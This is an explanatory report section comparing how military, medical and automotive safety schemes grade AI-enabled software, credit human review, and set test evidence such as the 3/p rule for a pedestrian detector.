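Each delivery robot follows satellite navigation for most of the route. Near the end, a separate switch hands control to an image-recognition network, which has to find the recipient among people who look similar, possibly in the rain. Unless something else can confirm the recipient's identity, the network alone determines who gets the package. A human check would help only if the checker had another way to recognise the recipient. A check added mainly to lower the control category could reduce the evidence required while leaving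 the system as dangerous as before.

Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, turns the research into proposed contract documents. The central one is an AI development plan, in which a developer would have to:

- explain why the task needs AI at all, since ordinary code is enough if the training data already cover every possible case;
- justify the AI's level of autonomy and say why a lower one would not do;
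- state where the training data come from, and whether outsiders will review them;
- list the kinds of case that are missing or rare in the data.

For a targeting aid, the list of rare cases might include former military buildings that civilians now use. Nagy derives such questions for five stages of development, from requirements to testing. They suit a learned model better than a line-by-line review of its code does, because they concern the data that determine its behaviour. But many of them, such as "Is it enough?" about training data, have no standard for an acceptable answer, so the plan would not yet replace the code analysis that index 1 requires.

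Programmes already have some freedom to adopt such tasks. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) lets a programme adapt the detailed tasks for each level if the buyer and the developer both approve. The guide also warns that a programme will probably fall short of the safety requirements if its contract does not specify the work.

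Two test guidebooks from 2025 cover AI more directly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, says that human monitoring must remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. If a person is the safeguard, testers should measure whether information arrives in time for that person to use it. The guidebook also warns of automation bias and of vague requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", which do not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best one. The guidebook would give testers good reason to challenge the second version of the targeting aid. But it does not set levels of rigour for AI, and it leaves fuller coverage of safety engineering to later editions.

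The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It recommends assurance cases, structured arguments that link each safety claim to evidence. It excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it would cover a drone that chose its own target but not software that recommended the same target to a person. MIL-STD-882E would grade both and could assign both index 1.

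The department has been considering a successor to revision E since 2021. Hales reports that a working group looked for a civilian replacement and rejected the only serious candidate, partly because that standard had no mandatory risk matrix. By October 2024, the group had identified 62 gaps in the current text (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). The Air Force would write revision F, and later G, only if the group recommended a revision and the department's standardization council approved it. Revision E with Change 1 was still in use on 1 May 2026, when the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued a local supplement adapting the standard's software matrix for one of its test centres.

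## Medicine: diagnostic software that informs, drives or replaces a decision

Medical regulators, like the US military, grade software partly by how much it contributes to a decision. Researchers have also given doctors wrong advice from a machine and counted how often the doctors noticed, which bears directly on how much credit to give human review.

### Four categories from two questions

The best-known scheme comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has its own medical purpose, such as a program that analyzes scans on an ordinary computer. It excludes software that controls a medical device, such as the code inside an infusion pump.

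The manufacturer states how severe the patient's situation is and how the software's information will be used. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. It is serious if the decision is not normally urgent but a mistake could have consequences such as an unnecessary biopsy. Information used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. Information that drives clinical management guides the next test or treatment. Information that informs clinical management only offers options or background and triggers no action in the near term.

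| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. If the software serves several conditions, the worst one determines its category.

The rows of IMDRF's table partly reflect whether a person can catch the software's errors. IMDRF assumes that users in a serious situation usually have time to detect a wrong recommendation, while urgency in a critical one may stop them from thinking it over. A serious situation therefore counts as critical if patients use the software without professional support. IMDRF does not seem to follow this rule in its own example of a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. It puts the program in category II, but the rule would move it to category III if patients used it alone.

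The factors that IMDRF lists as affecting patient safety also include how far users rely on the output and whether they can detect an error. Neither changes the category, which depends only on the manufacturer's statement of intended use. Two programs with the same statement get the same category even if doctors check one program's output and follow the other's without checking.

IMDRF presents the categories, which are not law, as a common vocabulary that regulators can adapt. A later document on the risks specific to software builds on them (IMDRF, 2025).

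### One stroke tool in three roles

Most strokes come from a blocked artery, and a clot-dissolving drug can save brain tissue if doctors give it quickly. Others come from bleeding, which the same drug can make fatal, so doctors need a brain scan before they decide whether to give it.

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to distinguish strokes caused by a blocked artery from those caused by bleeding. If the team treats the patient according to the network's diagnosis, the product is in category IV, and this use is one of IMDRF's examples of that category. If the network only moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue, the product is in category III, because IMDRF counts triage as driving clinical management. If the network's measurements appear beside a list of treatment options and the company says they are for information, the product is in category II.

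The network makes the same mistakes in all three products, with different effects. If it overlooks bleeding, the first product can lead directly to the wrong drug, the second delays the radiologist's reading, and the third does harm only if the doctor relies on it. A lower category is reasonable if a doctor actually reads the scan.

Category II requires that the software's information trigger no action in the near term, but almost every decision in an acute stroke is immediate. If doctors look at the measurements and order the drug five minutes later, the software is driving treatment, however it is labelled. The company could get the lower category by changing a sentence in its description, without changing the software or how hospitals use it.

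### A class that assumes the software will fail

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, uses three classes based on the harm that a software failure could cause.

| Class | Worst harm, after allowing for safeguards outside the software | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | no unacceptable risk of injury | planning, requirements and system tests |
| B | an injury that is not serious | also an architecture, checks of each unit and integration tests |
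| C | death or serious injury | also a detailed design of each unit |

The analyst assumes that the software will fail and considers what would prevent or limit the harm. Only safeguards outside the software count. They can be hardware, independent software or, since a 2015 amendment, a clinical procedure. For example, a program that sets an insulin pump's dose could kill a patient with an overdose, which puts it in class C. If a separate mechanical limiter prevents any dose large enough to cause serious injury, the program can be in class B. A limit written into the same program does not lower the class, because the analyst assumes that the program fails.

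The stroke tool can therefore be in IMDRF's category II and still in class C, since a wrong reading could kill a patient. The company might argue for a lower class because a radiologist reads every scan before anyone gives the drug. But if the analyst assumes that the network is wrong, that argument depends on how often the radiologist notices the error.

### Software that escapes device regulation

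In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and Congress decided in 2016 that some decision-support software is not a device at all. FDA (2026) explains the test in non-binding guidance. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from sensors;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as laboratory results or treatment guidelines;
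- it supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct it;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients is a device, because only advice to professionals can qualify.

To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it works and how well it did in validation studies. They should also show how the recommendation follows from the patient's own data and point out any missing data. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it shows how the patient matches each criterion in a published guideline. In FDA's example, a program trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram does not qualify, because the doctor cannot see which facts influenced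 the suggestion.

FDA also classes software for urgent decisions as a device. It reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. A stroke program is a device even if it processes no images and only uses a radiologist's written findings to indicate a drug or a transfer to a major stroke centre. FDA also treats the insulin calculation as time-critical, while IMDRF does not. FDA's position is more convincing on both points because it considers whether anyone could check the advice in time.

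Otherwise the test depends little on how bad a mistake could be. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can escape regulation, while one that counts white blood cells in a picture cannot. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exemption for AI that only does preparatory work for a human assessment.

The fourth condition is hard for a language model to meet. The model can produce a fluent rationale for any recommendation, but that rationale may not reflect how it reached the recommendation. A doctor could still check a cited guideline or laboratory value. Describing the training data well enough for a doctor to judge whether they represent the patient would be much harder for a general-purpose model. FDA has asked for comments on a competency-based approach to devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

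### What changed in January 2026

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software counted as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list, or calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

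Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software still fails the third condition and that FDA has chosen not to regulate it. The agency could reverse that choice without a change in the law. They also find the new boundary unclear. A program can predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without being regulated, but it becomes subject to regulation if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA does not say whether predictions for the next week or month would be regulated.

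The revision also moved most of the discussion of urgency and automation bias from the third condition to the fourth. Gonzalez and Newberger think this makes little practical difference, because failing either condition makes the software a device. The move does matter for the single-answer policy, which excuses a failure of the third condition but not the fourth. Developers may now also describe their algorithm in more general terms, with the most important information first.

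Lawyers disagree about how much FDA has deregulated. Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), does not see a fundamental shift, while Gonzalez and Newberger question whether FDA has put innovation somewhat ahead of patient safety. FDA made the changes without seeking public comment. The same day, it withdrew its guidance adopting international principles for the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports. The commissioner who announced the revision has since left, as has FDA's chief AI officer. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes uncertainty about who now leads the agency's AI work, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.

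### Model influence in drug decisions

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a scheme closer to a conventional assurance level. It covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. The company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it, then rates the model's risk on two axes. That risk determines how much evidence the company needs to show that the model is credible.

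One axis is decision consequence, or how much harm a wrong decision could do. The other is model influence, which Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes as how much the model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence.

BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes an FDA example involving a drug with a life-threatening side effect. An AI model selects which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital. The model's influence is high because its output alone determines how staff monitor each participant, and the consequence of an error is high because someone at risk could be sent home.

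Suppose 50 participants are at high risk and the model wrongly marks 5 of them for discharge. If an independent blood test catches 4 of those 5, only one goes home. The consequence of a wrong decision is the same, but the model's influence on the decision is lower. A doctor's signature on the discharge form would not reduce that influence if the doctor had read only the model's output, because it adds no evidence. Model influence is therefore a better basis for crediting human review than IMDRF's distinction between driving and informing, which depends on how the manufacturer describes the software.

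The scheme is not yet in force. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called it a draft in mid-2026, as did IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide, in October.

### How often doctors catch wrong advice

All these schemes depend on what professionals do when the software is wrong. In the classic experiment, whose results appear in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

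| Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Reduction in the advisor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.2 times |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 times |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.8 times |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If the system gave 100 wrong suggestions, about 55 wrong ratings would remain after a very experienced radiologist had checked them, a 1.8-fold reduction. A chemical plant may claim a tenfold reduction for an operator, which would leave 10.

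These radiologists were trained for exactly this task and had independent information, the mammogram itself, in front of them. The experiment therefore suggests that independent information is necessary but not sufficient for human credit, because people may not use it once they have seen a plausible answer.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a less extreme result in a randomised trial with a language model, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites as clear evidence of automation bias in physicians. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and access to the model's recommendations. One group got sound recommendations throughout, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points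 after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar pattern in a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds. Wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved alone, so it led some people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided.

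### When doctors ignore good advice

Doctors do not always defer to software. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

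The physicians in this trial gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them. Some probably dismissed its correct answers, and others may not have known how to query it well. This complicates the case for human review, because a reviewer can reject good outputs as well as bad ones. The best models are now much better than the one tested, so overruling their correct answers may do more harm.

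Other trials have found that doctors do better with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later randomised trial of the same model found a modest improvement in patient-care tasks, and that the benefits may be larger when doctors are trained in AI. Its own study tested spoken consultations in which an AI made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient, and it also found a sign of overreliance.

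*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a clearer gain from a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases. Some had no AI support. The others saw a language model's diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2% compared with no support, 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone, and 9.7% compared with the list.

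In 2022 FDA preferred lists to single answers, presumably because a list leaves more for the doctor to decide. In this experiment, one answer with its reasoning worked better than a list. FDA's new tolerance of single answers may therefore do little harm if doctors can follow the reasoning, though a trial with radiologists cannot establish this for every kind of advice.

### Training, explanations and evidence from real clinics

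The evidence that training or explanations reduce automation bias is mixed. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, but wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without the training.

Explanations helped the radiologists on average, and the researchers concluded that the reasoning made the model's mistakes easier to find. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Both findings can hold, because a good explanation persuades doctors to accept correct answers they would otherwise have rejected, which raises average performance, but may also persuade them to accept wrong ones.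 To support credit for human review, a trial therefore has to report the cases with wrong advice separately.

The same review finds that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. That suggests making advice easier to verify, for example by linking each claim to the laboratory result that supports it.

Evidence from ordinary care is more reassuring but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with more than 2,000 patients, some of whom talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying these patients from the physicians' notes, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians apparently did not copy the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show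 what physicians would have done with a dangerous recommendation.

### How much human credit the numbers support

An advisor can improve decisions on average even if people are poor at catching its mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases alone, in 90 of 100 with sound advice and in 40 of 100 with wrong advice. If the advisor is wrong in 10% of cases, the doctor who uses it is right in 85 of 100. The hospital has a good reason to use the advisor as long as its error rate is below 30%. But the doctor still makes the wrong decision in 6 of every 10 cases where the advice is wrong, so the doctor's review reduces the number of failures caused by wrong advice by a factor of only about 1.7.

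A hospital could count the better average as a benefit of the whole system, but it should not assume that the doctor will catch nine out of ten of the advisor's wrong recommendations. None of the experiments supports that rate, let alone the 95% assumed for the better-equipped control room in the nuclear example. Without local evidence, the prudent course is to give no credit for human review when deriving the advisor's assurance level.

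The percentages from these experiments are not reliable estimates for other industries. A wrong mammogram rating is often off by one step on a scale, and people may be better at noticing advice that would obviously kill someone. A plant operator who follows bad advice may also see the pressure rise and have time to reverse the action, while a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years. But the doctors in these experiments worked in quiet conditions with few competing tasks, and pilots and targeting reviewers often have less time and worse information.

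The frequency of errors matters too. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than would be acceptable in a product in use. People who see one error in a thousand cases may trust the system more and check it less, so they could be more likely to miss the errors that a better model still makes.

A hospital could measure how often staff miss the model's errors with simulator sessions like those suggested for the nuclear control room. Staff would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row to support a miss rate below 1 in 10, by the same arithmetic as for testing a model. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real mistakes and be about as rare. If one case in 100 contained an error, the test would need 2,900 cases, or 58 working days for a radiologist who read 50 scans a day.

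## A car: a learned pedestrian detector and the proof its level demands

Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, give each hazardous failure an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The level depends partly on what share of people could still prevent the harm, and the standard includes figures for that share. Medical schemes give credit for a human reviewer without specifying how often the reviewer has to catch the software's mistakes.

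Suppose a carmaker develops a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself in town while its driver supervises. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images, and the car brakes for those in its path. The failure to be graded is a missed pedestrian, where the network fails to detect someone in the car's path and the car drives on.

### How three ratings set the level

The engineers assign the level in a hazard analysis and risk assessment. For each failure in each driving situation, they rate the severity of the harm, the exposure (how often the situation arises) and the controllability (how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm). *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) gives the classes as follows.

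| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no injuries | incredible | controllable in general |
| 1 | light or moderate injuries | less than once a year for most drivers | at least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | severe injuries | a few times a year | at least 90% can avoid harm |
| 3 | life-threatening or fatal injuries | once a month or more | fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
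| 4 | | almost every drive | |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut for finding the level by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower or any class number is 0, the failure gets no ASIL, and the carmaker's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

A car in town can kill a pedestrian and meets pedestrians on almost every drive, so this failure rates S3 and E4. The level then depends on controllability. It is ASIL B if the failure is easy to control (C1), ASIL C if it is normally controllable (C2) and ASIL D if it is difficult to control (C3).

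The car industry gives credit for human intervention through controllability ratings. A C2 rating means that up to 1 driver in 10 may fail to avoid harm, the same failure rate that HSE normally accepts for a plant operator, and it lowers the level by one step. A C1 rating means that at most 1 in 100 may fail, and it lowers the level by two steps.

These ratings are based on an average driver who is fit to drive and has ordinary training. A supervising driver can see the pedestrian through the windscreen, and so has better independent information than the MCAS pilots had, but has only a second or two to act and little practice in overruling the car. After watching the car brake correctly for hundreds of pedestrians, the driver may well wait to see whether it brakes for the next one. The same failure could therefore go from C1 in the first week to C3 within a year, even if the car doesn't change.

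### Taking the driver out

If the car has no driver, nobody on board can be expected to brake. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) describes controllability as generally very low for highly automated vehicles with passengers. Without passengers, controllability depends on the other people on the road. Some pedestrians will jump aside, but a carmaker could hardly argue that 90% would do so in time. Missing a pedestrian is therefore rated C3, and the level is D.

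Removing the supervising driver raises the risk by more than the change of level shows. Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian once an hour and the network misses 1 in 10,000. If the driver catches 99% of the misses, the car hits someone about once in a million hours. Without the driver, it hits someone about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often, but the level rises only from B to D. If drivers catch only 80% of the misses, the failure is already C3 and the level is already D. Removing them makes collisions five times as frequent, but the level stays the same because D is the highest.

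A carmaker can lower the level by limiting the car's speed. In Khastgir and colleagues' rules for a driverless pod, hitting a walking pedestrian is S3 above 16 km/h, S2 between 11 and 16 km/h, and S1 below 11 km/h. With E4 and C3, the level falls from D to C and then to B.

Their controllability rules are less convincing for this failure. They base controllability on the pod's braking strength, its distance from the obstacle and the time left before a collision. That makes some sense if a motor fault pushes the pod forwards, but a pod that has not detected a pedestrian will not use its brakes. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that engineers should rate a hazard as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms. Otherwise a design feature could lower the level it is supposed to meet.

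### How far assessors agree

The method assumes that competent engineers would give the same failure the same level. Khastgir and colleagues tested this with 12 people who had experience of automotive safety assessments. In three groups of four, they analysed a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and an emergency stop button. They rated two events: the pod runs into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod brakes when it should not.

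In the first round, the groups rated the collision A, B and C, and the braking QM, A and B. The researchers then mixed the groups and asked again. This time two groups rated the collision C, the second-strictest level, and the third rated it QM, which means it needs no ASIL. All three had agreed on S3, so they must have disagreed about exposure or controllability. No group chose D in either round, although the pod had no driver and the researchers considered E4 almost certain.

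The researchers supplied rules for rating severity and controllability in the last two rounds. In the third round, the three groups gave three different levels for each event. In the fourth, they all rated the braking A but still differed by up to two levels on the collision. Khastgir and colleagues conclude that the rules reduced variation, but the evidence is weak because there were only three groups and two events, and the controllability ratings varied more after the rules were introduced. The disagreement is harder to dismiss, because eight of the participants were specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions about ISO 26262.

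Exposure had no rating rules, and its ratings varied most for the collision. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) suggests this may be because exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up. A car may meet a crossing pedestrian on every drive and still spend very little time in front of one. Cost may also influence the ratings. Khastgir and colleagues note that higher levels require much more work, which gives companies a reason to prefer lower ones.

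More recent evidence is better but narrow. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses. Two engineers reviewed every case independently and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. But the two had first studied the same definitions and difficult examples, and they were reviewing existing analyses. All the cases concerned one malfunction, unintended drive force. Agreement may be much lower for a new kind of product, such as the pod.

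Language models did far worse on these cases. The best of nine scored 0.261 out of 1 for the ASIL on a measure that gives every level equal weight. Controllability was a major source of error. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that they wrongly rated QM, meaning that no special safety work is needed, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

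### Three divided by the failure probability

After assigning the level, the carmaker has to show that the network meets it. The most direct evidence is a test in which the network is shown many pedestrians and misses none. A short calculation gives the number of pedestrians needed, and the same calculation gives the test counts in the nuclear, aviation and medical examples.

If the network misses each pedestrian with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent trials without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a failure probability of *p* or less with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a network as bad as *p* would pass at most 5% of the time:

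(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing a failure probability of 0.01 therefore takes 300 failure-free trials, and showing 0.0001 takes 30,000. For a failure rate per hour, the same rule gives the number of hours. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours, which would take 3 billion failure-free hours to show. A fleet of 1,000 test cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would need more than 800 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from about 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*.

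In the example above, detecting 30,000 pedestrians without a miss would support the miss rate of 1 in 10,000 assumed for the supervised car. To be as safe without a driver, the car needs a network that misses at most 1 pedestrian in a million, which would take a test of 3 million pedestrians without a miss. If each car met one pedestrian an hour, the same fleet would meet that many in about ten months.

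By the same rule, about 30 drivers would have to face the failure and all avoid harm to support C2, and about 300 to support C1. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* compares the ratings of 15 experts with the judgements of 49 ordinary drivers in a simulator. Even if all 49 drivers in a study of that size avoided a collision, the result would support C2 but not C1.

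The rule's most important assumption is that the test conditions match those in use. Suppose that 2% of the pedestrians the car will meet are wearing dark clothes on unlit roads, but only 30 of the 30,000 in the test are. Thirty trials cannot rule out a miss rate of 1 in 10 for this group, and another 30,000 trials in daylight would not change that. If 1 in 10 were the true rate, the network would miss at least 1 in 500 pedestrians overall, 20 times the rate the test seemed to establish.

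The trials must also be independent. A camera may record 300 images of one person crossing the road, but they are closer to one trial than to 300. The developers must not have used the test pedestrians to choose or correct the network, and they must not change the network after the test. The labels must include every pedestrian, because if the labellers overlook someone, the detector's failure to find that person will not be counted as a miss.

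Simulation can add rare cases, such as a child running out at dusk. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) advises developers to check a simulator against real tests before relying on it. Developers would still have to weight each simulated case by how often it occurs in real traffic, and they may not know that frequency for the rarest cases.

### What ISO 26262 asks of the software

ISO 26262 does not require this calculation for software. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), engineers give the hazard's level to a safety goal, such as braking for pedestrians in the car's path, and then to every requirement derived from that goal. The level determines how strongly the standard recommends each development method. For example, the standard highly recommends testing software against its requirements at every level, but comparing the design model with the finished code only at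 levels C and D.

For a neural network, such a comparison could show that the chip in the car gives the same outputs as the trained network in the laboratory, but not that either would recognise a person in a wheelchair. In 2022, ISO 26262 was the only safety standard Sovrano and Masetti knew of that allowed AI, and it did so only by not mentioning it. A carmaker could follow every method that applies and still know little about how often the network misses a pedestrian.

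The detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning, because the network may work exactly as its developers built it and still not be good enough. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers performance limits of this kind.

### Two scales for AI in a safety system

TR 5469 helps engineers decide whether existing safety standards can cover an AI component. Its first scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does. The car examples here are illustrative.

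| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of a safety-related system, can make its decisions automatically | a network that decides when to brake |
| A2 | part of a safety-related system, cannot make its decisions | a network that checks a camera for faults |
| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | a tool that tunes the braking software |
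| B2 | used only in development, with no automatic decisions | a tool that suggests test cases |
| C | outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | a route planner that avoids crowded streets |
| D | outside the safety function and isolated from it | an entertainment system |

The other scale is the technology class. Engineers can develop and review class I AI under existing functional safety standards alone. A simple formula with hand-set parameters would usually qualify. Class II AI needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

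At usage level D, existing standards are enough whatever the class, and the AI may keep learning in service. At every other level, the AI has to stop learning before it enters service. Class I AI can then follow existing standards, and class II AI needs extra requirements suited to its use. TR 5469 offers no route for class III AI outside level D.

The pedestrian detector is at level A1. ISO/IEC would place the conventional software libraries that run a deep network in class I, and the network itself more likely in class II or III. To justify class II, the carmaker has to specify what extra evidence would suffice. For detecting people, that evidence includes a large set of test cases, and the 3/*p* rule applies here because the number of cases depends on the target failure rate and the desired confidence.

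Advisory functions are harder to classify. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that shows operators how leaking hydrogen may spread. Its developers chose level D because an independent conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. But TR 5469 puts AI at level C if it changes how often a safety system has to act. If wrong predictions led operators to let leaks grow, the shutdown system would have to act more often. Level C therefore seems the safer choice, although ISO/IEC accepts either level for some systems that assist human supervisors.

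*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from the German workplace safety and standards commission KAN, criticises a draft of TR 5469 because its usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. This matters little if engineers also assign an ASIL, which would distinguish a lorry on a motorway from a shuttle at walking pace. The article's more serious objection is that the technology classes depend on whether suitable standards exist, not on the features of the technology. A developer therefore has to work out whether a network can be verified before choosing its class.

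*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes another proposal that does consider the technology, combining the required SIL with the complexity of the AI's input and the unpredictability of its output. Camera images of a busy street would probably count heavily against the detector on that scale, even though its output is simple.

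### Standards in preparation

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, with requirements that developers can follow. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, the British Standards Institution. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing safety standards. The requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, and AI tools used in development. Part 3 contains examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft in April 2026.

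The third edition of IEC 61508 would give TS 22440 a formal role. According to the draft scope of its first part, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, the draft scope mentions only that SILs can apply to the hardware running the software. The 2010 edition, by contrast, advises against AI, which *AI at work* (2021), like Braband and Schäbe, interprets as referring to AI that corrects errors.

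The new edition is not yet in force. The vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3, on software, in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the capability its developers have achieved.

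Carmakers already have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*), which ISO completed in late 2024. It covers both AI that malfunctions and AI that performs too poorly, so it applies to a missed pedestrian in either case. Its framework includes safety requirements, data quality, design, testing and the evidence for an overall safety argument. BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the proposal that led to TS 22440, notes that the car specification was inspired by TR 5469.

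### A simpler component that checks the network

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that, on the evidence available so far, developers cannot show that AI complies with conventional good practice and need alternative safety arguments. One such argument is that the car doesn't depend on the network alone.

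ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between two components at lower levels if each can prevent the harm without the other. The two levels must add up to the original, counting A as 1 and D as 4, so two components at B can share an ASIL D requirement. The split that helps AI most assigns all of level D to a conventional component, so the network needs only QM. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* notes that the components have to be independent, redundant and diverse, so that a common cause does not make both fail.

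This can work well when the network detects a pedestrian who is not there. If the car brakes hard on a fast road, the car behind may hit it. A simple checker could limit the braking at high speed unless a radar confirms an obstacle. Engineers can verify such a checker by conventional methods, because it uses only the speed, the braking command and the radar reading. But the car would also brake less hard at high speed for a real pedestrian whom the radar missed. ISO/IEC warns that a network under very simple limits may behave much like the limiter, which removes the reason for having the network.

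A missed pedestrian is much harder to catch. The network's output is an empty road, which is valid and usually correct, so no limit on the output can expose the error. The checker must detect the pedestrian itself, and if conventional software could do that reliably, the carmaker would not need the network.

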